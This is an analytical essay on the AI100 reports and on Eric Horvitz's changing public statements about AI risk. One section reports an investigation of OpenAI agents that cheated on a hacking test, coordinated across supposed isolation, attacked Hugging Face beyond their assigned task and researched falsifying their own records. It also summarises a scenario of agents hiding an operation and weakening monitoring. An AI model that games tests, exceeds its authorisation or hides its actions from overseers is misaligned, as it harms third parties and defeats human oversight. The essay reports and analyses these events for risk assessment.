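The panel was also concerned about control in a political sense. It found that the public had had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI, that a few American and Chinese organisations dominated frontier work, and that governments had reached little international agreement. Stanford HAI's announcement links to a Financial Times article about the report, "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'", which argues that deploying AI is a collective choice, not an inevitability. People can give up control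 by handing over decisions one at a time, even if no machine takes it from them. This is close to the "slow, insidious course of refinement" in Horvitz's framing memo, although the memo's end point was superintelligence.

The panel was more modest about forecasting than its predecessors. It wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be, and that if the pace continued, the next five years should be just as surprising. It also warned that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Still, it suggested that scaling, or using ever more data and computing power, was running into limits, and that progress would depend more on better algorithms and on giving models more time to reason.

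### What a consensus report can establish

The change from "no cause for concern" to "now emerging" in ten years is weak evidence of a trend in expert opinion, because different people wrote each report and the committee asked them different things. It asked Littman's panel for its views on the dangers of AI in general but did not ask Stone's. The reports of 2021 and 2026 are easier to compare because the 2026 panel answered the same standing questions as the 2021 panel and also had to measure developments against that panel's assessments.

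A consensus report is good evidence of what every panel member was willing to sign. This is useful when the facts are well known, such as whether hospitals were using AI in 2016, but much less useful for an unlikely disaster. Suppose 14 members of a 17-person panel think the chance of catastrophe within 15 years is practically zero, and three put it at 5%. All 17 could honestly sign a statement that there is no imminent threat. Readers would not learn that three of the experts think the risk is far too high, which is the most important fact about the group.

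In Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks*, Stone said in 2021 that AI100's reports were unusual because "AI insiders" wrote them, by which he meant people who build AI or study its effects on society for a living. Insiders are the best judges of what a current system can do, but they have no obvious advantage in predicting a breakthrough that would make their own methods obsolete. The 2021 panel, for example, underestimated scaling. Insiders also have some interest in their field's good name.

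Wooldridge's panel publicly revisited the earlier answers, as Horvitz had hoped later panels would. So far, this practice has helped panels find mistakes more than avoid them.

### Testing the 2016 reason on a real case

The reason that Stone's panel gave in 2016, the absence of machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, is easier to check than its consensus. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents at OpenAI came surprisingly close to that description. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

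Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how agents had behaved on a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, and each had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other.

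About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

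The evidence that the agents had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" is strongest for intent. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and they joined it anyway. The goals were also long-term by the standards of software. Projects to fool the scorer continued for days as new agents arrived and took over work from others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent coordinated hundreds of others.

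"Self-sustaining" fits less well. OpenAI had started all of these agents, and the activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Their goals grew out of the test. The agents had been told to pass it, and they tried so hard that they attacked another company, which nobody had told them to do.

METR acknowledged that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that its data missed a small fraction of the activity. These weaknesses could change some of the numbers, but they are unlikely to change the main finding that agents pursued a shared, unauthorised aim over several days on a large scale.

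This weakens the 2016 report's reasoning more than its prediction. "The near future" in 2016 need not include 2026, so the prediction may have been right. But the report treated machines with lasting goals of their own as the danger to watch for. The OpenAI agents ran only briefly and were pursuing a goal they had been given, yet they coordinated an attack that no one had ordered. The absence of machines with lasting goals of their own is therefore little reason for comfort.

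The incident fell far short of a threat to humankind. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR's findings contain no sign of a plan to harm people or seize power. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was nonetheless alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She stressed that this was her personal view.

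Cotra argues that one more jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed them more and more of its work. She thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, by February 2027.

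The argument is weakest in its step from a test score to lasting power, because more skill at cheating does not by itself give agents a reason to want an operation that outlives the test. A commenter on the essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, and that the agents were just trying hard to finish a task for which deception was useful. Cotra granted that they had made little effort to be stealthy or plan for the long term, but she thought they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators. To deceive the scorer, they had already researched how to falsify their own records, which people also use to find out what an agent has done. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places, on a small scale.

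## What Horvitz himself has said about AI risk since 2015

Horvitz made three public statements about AI risk in January 2015, about a year after he took the AI100 proposal to Stanford. First he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). His name is third on the list, after Russell and Dietterich. Russell and colleagues called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter itself mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, could therefore sign it alongside people who found this far-fetched. Horvitz's signature counts against only the last of the four sceptical claims (that a catastrophe is impossible, unlikely, not imminent or not worth studying).

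In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post published on a computing blog on 26 January, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) wrote that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties". A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that they were playing down existential risk, in a post now titled *(misleading title removed)*. The critic quoted a passage that put out-of-control superintelligences in the same category as a self-driving car that runs people over when told to hurry, because in both cases people have given the machine the wrong instructions. The comparison does make the danger sound like a simple mistake in wording, but Russell, who takes the danger seriously, also makes badly specified objectives central to his account of it.

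By the end of the month Horvitz had been much blunter. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted a video he made after winning an AAAI prize. He mentioned concerns that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligences and added, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." This is a strong claim that catastrophe is unlikely, but his reason was that "we will be very proactive" in how people put AI systems to use, so the prediction holds only if somebody does the safety work.

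### Five risks and a reason for doubt

In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a longer version of the blog post. Unlike the interim report, it gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. They wrote that a runaway process conflicts with what researchers know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes as it grows. For many reasoning problems, the work roughly doubles with each item added, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. If designing a better AI is like that, each generation of machines will gain less than the last and the explosion will fizzle out.

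This is a decent argument against a runaway process, but it gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible, because human brains face the same limits and complexity theory does not set those limits anywhere near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had explored the question formally in any depth, and that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

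They also wrote that an autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks" if someone gave it access to large weapons systems, a major share of the financial markets, or devices that can synthesise billions of biologically active molecules.

Most of the article is about five nearer risks:

- Bugs, which are harder to exclude when a system has learned its behaviour from data.
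- Cyberattacks, including attacks that corrupt the training data or the preferences built into a system.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that carries out an order literally when the person meant something more sensible.
- Shared autonomy, where control passes quickly between a person and a machine. Pilots have misread the situation when taking over from an autopilot, and some airliners have had accidents as a result.
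- Socioeconomic effects, such as lost jobs and a more unequal distribution of wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz treated superintelligence as part of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, in which a system follows instructions too literally. They wrote that "many" of the dystopian scenarios were variations on this problem, and that an AI system should work out what people intend and stop to ask for directions. That is good advice for a self-driving car, but less reassuring for a very capable system, which might understand what people want and still pursue something else.

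They write that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control by "any pathway", even if they judge the risks "very small and far in the future". This combines two of the sceptical claims, that the risks are unlikely and that they are not imminent, with a clear rejection of the claim that the subject isn't worth studying. The next sentence begins "More importantly" and turns to the five nearer risks.

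### Senators, slides and worst cases

On 30 November 2016 Horvitz testified to a US Senate subcommittee, speaking "in my role at Microsoft". His written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), included some of the numbers missing from his 2014 argument about the harm of delay. He cited two estimates of how many Americans die each year from preventable hospital errors, one of more than 250,000 and the other of more than 400,000, and he thought AI could save tens of thousands of those lives. He gave no comparable estimate of the harm AI might do.

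In the passage on safety, Horvitz mentioned fears that smart systems might modify their own "operating parameters and machinery". He told the senators that such concerns pointed to directions for research, but didn't say whether he shared them. His proposed remedies included verification, failsafe design, and control methods that keep the chance of failure below a chosen level. He noted that the guarantees from those control methods depend on assumptions about the world, which people worried about superintelligence doubt will hold.

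In December, for a presentation on AI100, Horvitz made a slide headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". On it he quoted the 2016 study panel's finding that AI is not an "imminent threat to humankind". The slides leave out the panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably not possible. This omission is weak evidence of his views, but it fits everything else he has said. He has called catastrophe unlikely and relayed the view that it is not imminent, but he has not called it impossible.

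In early 2017, Horvitz and the physicist Lawrence Krauss brought some 40 scientists, security experts and policy specialists to Arizona State University for a workshop on "Adverse AI Outcomes". Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn funded it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. Participants submitted worst-case scenarios set five to 25 years ahead, which had to be technically realistic. A red team then played the attackers in the winning scenarios, and a blue team tried to stop them.

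The blue team did badly against a cyberweapon that hides itself and spreads beyond its target. The team argued that such a weapon would need so much computing power that defenders would notice it. The red team replied that attackers could hide the activity behind something innocuous, such as an addictive video game. Like the panel's 2009 malware warning, the reported scenarios mostly involved human attackers, which the red-and-blue format makes likely. According to Krauss, some of the gloomier backers had found Horvitz's outlook too positive when planning began. Horvitz still wanted people to think through bad outcomes "in more detail than we have before".

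Horvitz was evidently on good terms with people who worried about AI risk, since the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI 2017* lists him on that conference's scientific organising committee. In July, Horvitz (2017) wrote in *AI, people, and society*, an editorial for Science, that experts needed to talk to "bridge differences of opinion" about superintelligence and malevolent AI. He did not say who was right, but suggested that the experts specify how events might unfold and bring in engineers who know about verification and security. "Some panelists" had wanted something similar in 2009, but this time Horvitz recommended it under his own name.

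### GPT-4, the pause and the extinction statement

Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021) quoted Horvitz as "impressed" with the panel's insights in AI100's second report. His praise was general and didn't mention the panel's view of superintelligence, so we learn little from it about his own views on AI risk.

OpenAI gave Microsoft early access to GPT-4 in 2022, when Horvitz chaired Aether, a Microsoft committee that examines the possible harms of AI. In *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023), an essay on Microsoft's blog, he wrote that the model left him "awestruck" and that the improvement on GPT-3.5 felt like a "phase transition". In 2015, by contrast, he and Dietterich had reported "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. He arranged for 20 experts to try GPT-4 before its release and asked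 them how AI could help humanity flourish and how society could get the most benefit from it. Neither question was about catastrophe, though the essay mentions malicious actors and unintended consequences.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and more than 20,000 people signed it. Mathews (2023) asked Horvitz about the letter in a Fortune interview, *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts*. Horvitz said he respected the signatories and found their concern reasonable, but he called the request "ill-defined" and doubted that a pause was feasible. He wanted companies and governments to "jump in, as opposed to pause", with more investment in understanding, guiding and even regulating AI. He said he would prefer "an acceleration of research and development".

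His complaint about vagueness was fair. But the people asking for a pause were worried that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and Horvitz admitted in the same interview that nobody understood everything happening inside these models. Speeding up both kinds of research does not make understanding catch up.

Mathews then asked what worried him most and least. He most feared disinformation, manipulation and impersonation by "bad human actors". He was "least concerned" about AI taking over and outsmarting people in a way they couldn't escape, which he described as one of the "science-fiction-centric notions that scare people". He still ranked takeover last after seeing GPT-4, but we can't tell from a ranking how probable he thought it was.

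A month later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Horvitz is among the signatories. His signature is almost certainly genuine, because the organisers verified names by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

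Horvitz does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could endorse it. It also does not specify how extinction would happen. It would cover a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which fits Horvitz's worry about bad actors better than a takeover does. Even so, "global priority" is much stronger than "worth studying", and it is hard to reconcile with his calling a takeover, the best-known route to extinction, his smallest concern.

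### Toxins and power stations

In his 2024 essay, Horvitz named the "recognized risks" as those to information and media integrity, biosecurity, fairness, safety and reliability, and privacy and security. He did not list extinction. He also worried about subtler effects on human dignity and agency, citing *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), which sets out ten priorities for AI. He had drawn these up with three past, present and future chairs of AI100's standing committee.

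Horvitz has also worked on biosecurity. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. At MIT in October 2025, he described how his team had used AI to generate variants of a toxin that one company's screening system passed as safe, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). A government official suggested calling this "the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity" and advised the team not to distribute its paper. A zero-day is a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team kept the work confidential at first and later published it in Science.

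Here Horvitz treated a possible catastrophe as urgent before anyone was known to have caused one, as the AAAI panel had done with malware. In both cases he could name the attacker and test the attack. Nobody could run such a test on a superintelligence, which may explain much of why he has treated that risk differently.

In February 2026 Horvitz spoke at Stanford's business school. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports that he expected AI to change the "trajectory of human existence" and thought the full effects would take decades to become clear. When a former student asked about safety assessments, he answered that AI companies would at some point "become like electric power companies". The reporter took him to mean that AI companies can't guarantee safety in every later use of their models.

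The analogy works for misuse, since a power station isn't to blame for a faulty toaster, but it doesn't cover an accident at the power station itself. Five months later, during one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer was involved.

### Did he change his mind?

| Statement | Chance of catastrophe | Timing | Worth working on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Not given | Not given | Yes |
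| BBC, January 2015 | Loss of control won't happen | "Long-term prospect" | Yes, by being "proactive" |
| *Rise of Concerns about AI*, October 2015 | "Very small" | "Far in the future" | Yes, after nearer risks |
| Senate testimony, 2016 | Not given | Not given | Yes |
| Science editorial, 2017 | Experts differ | Not given | Yes |
| Fortune, April 2023 | Takeover is his least concern | Not given | Yes, instead of a pause |
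| Extinction statement, 2023 | Not given | Not given | Yes, as a "global priority" |

GPT-4 probably did not change Horvitz's mind about AI risk, although comparing only the BBC interview with the extinction statement would suggest that it did. In the Fortune interview in April 2023, when he had known GPT-4 for more than half a year, he still dismissed a takeover as science fiction. He would have had to change his mind within weeks, and the risks he listed in 2024 do not reflect such a change.

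Horvitz seems to have supported research throughout while doubting that catastrophe would happen. His view of how fast AI was progressing did change. He told Mathews that AI was "going faster than we thought", and his later statements do not repeat the phrase "far in the future". Slow progress had been one of the main reasons for the AAAI panel's comfort in 2009. Horvitz seems to have lost that reason without becoming much more worried about machines taking over, and he has not explained what replaced it.

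### What his employer stands to gain

Horvitz has worked at Microsoft for more than 30 years, and the company has a large financial stake in AI. In 2015 he told the BBC that AI would be the "next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" for big technology firms. A pause in 2023 would have hurt Microsoft just as it was introducing a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. His preference for regulating particular uses of AI through existing agencies also suits a company that builds general-purpose models, and it leaves no obvious agency responsible for loss of control.

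Microsoft's publicity sometimes went further than he did. Linn (2015), in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s what researchers are doing*, a company post promoting *Rise of Concerns about AI*, added "Another risk to consider: Fear," which is not among the article's five risks. In 2023 Horvitz defended the company over layoffs in a team that worked on AI ethics. He described the team as small and peripheral, and estimated that more than 120 people had worked on making Bing's chatbot and related products safe. Both points may be true, but his word is weak evidence for them because he is a company executive.

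On the other hand, Horvitz has said and done things that do not help sell AI. He admitted that nobody fully understands the models, wanted academics to have access to them, and showed that AI could defeat a safeguard against biological weapons. He and his wife also funded AI100 themselves. The extinction statement is weaker evidence of his independence than it looks, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed it, evidently without threatening their companies' business.

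His employer's interests probably explain his policy preferences better than they explain his basic scepticism. Many academics on the AAAI panel shared that scepticism in 2009, when far less money was at stake. His employer's interests also don't affect whether the point about computational complexity is correct.

It is harder to establish how worried Horvitz is in private. None of these statements includes a probability, and "very small" might mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Dietterich had to agree to every word of their article, and signatories to the extinction statement had to accept a sentence someone else wrote. The Fortune interview is better evidence, because he had to answer directly, but he was still speaking as a Microsoft executive. His choice of work takes more commitment than a signature, and he has put years into deepfakes and, more recently, DNA screening. But scientists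 also choose problems they think they can solve, so a researcher who privately feared superintelligence most, but had no idea how to test for it, might spend his time in much the same way.
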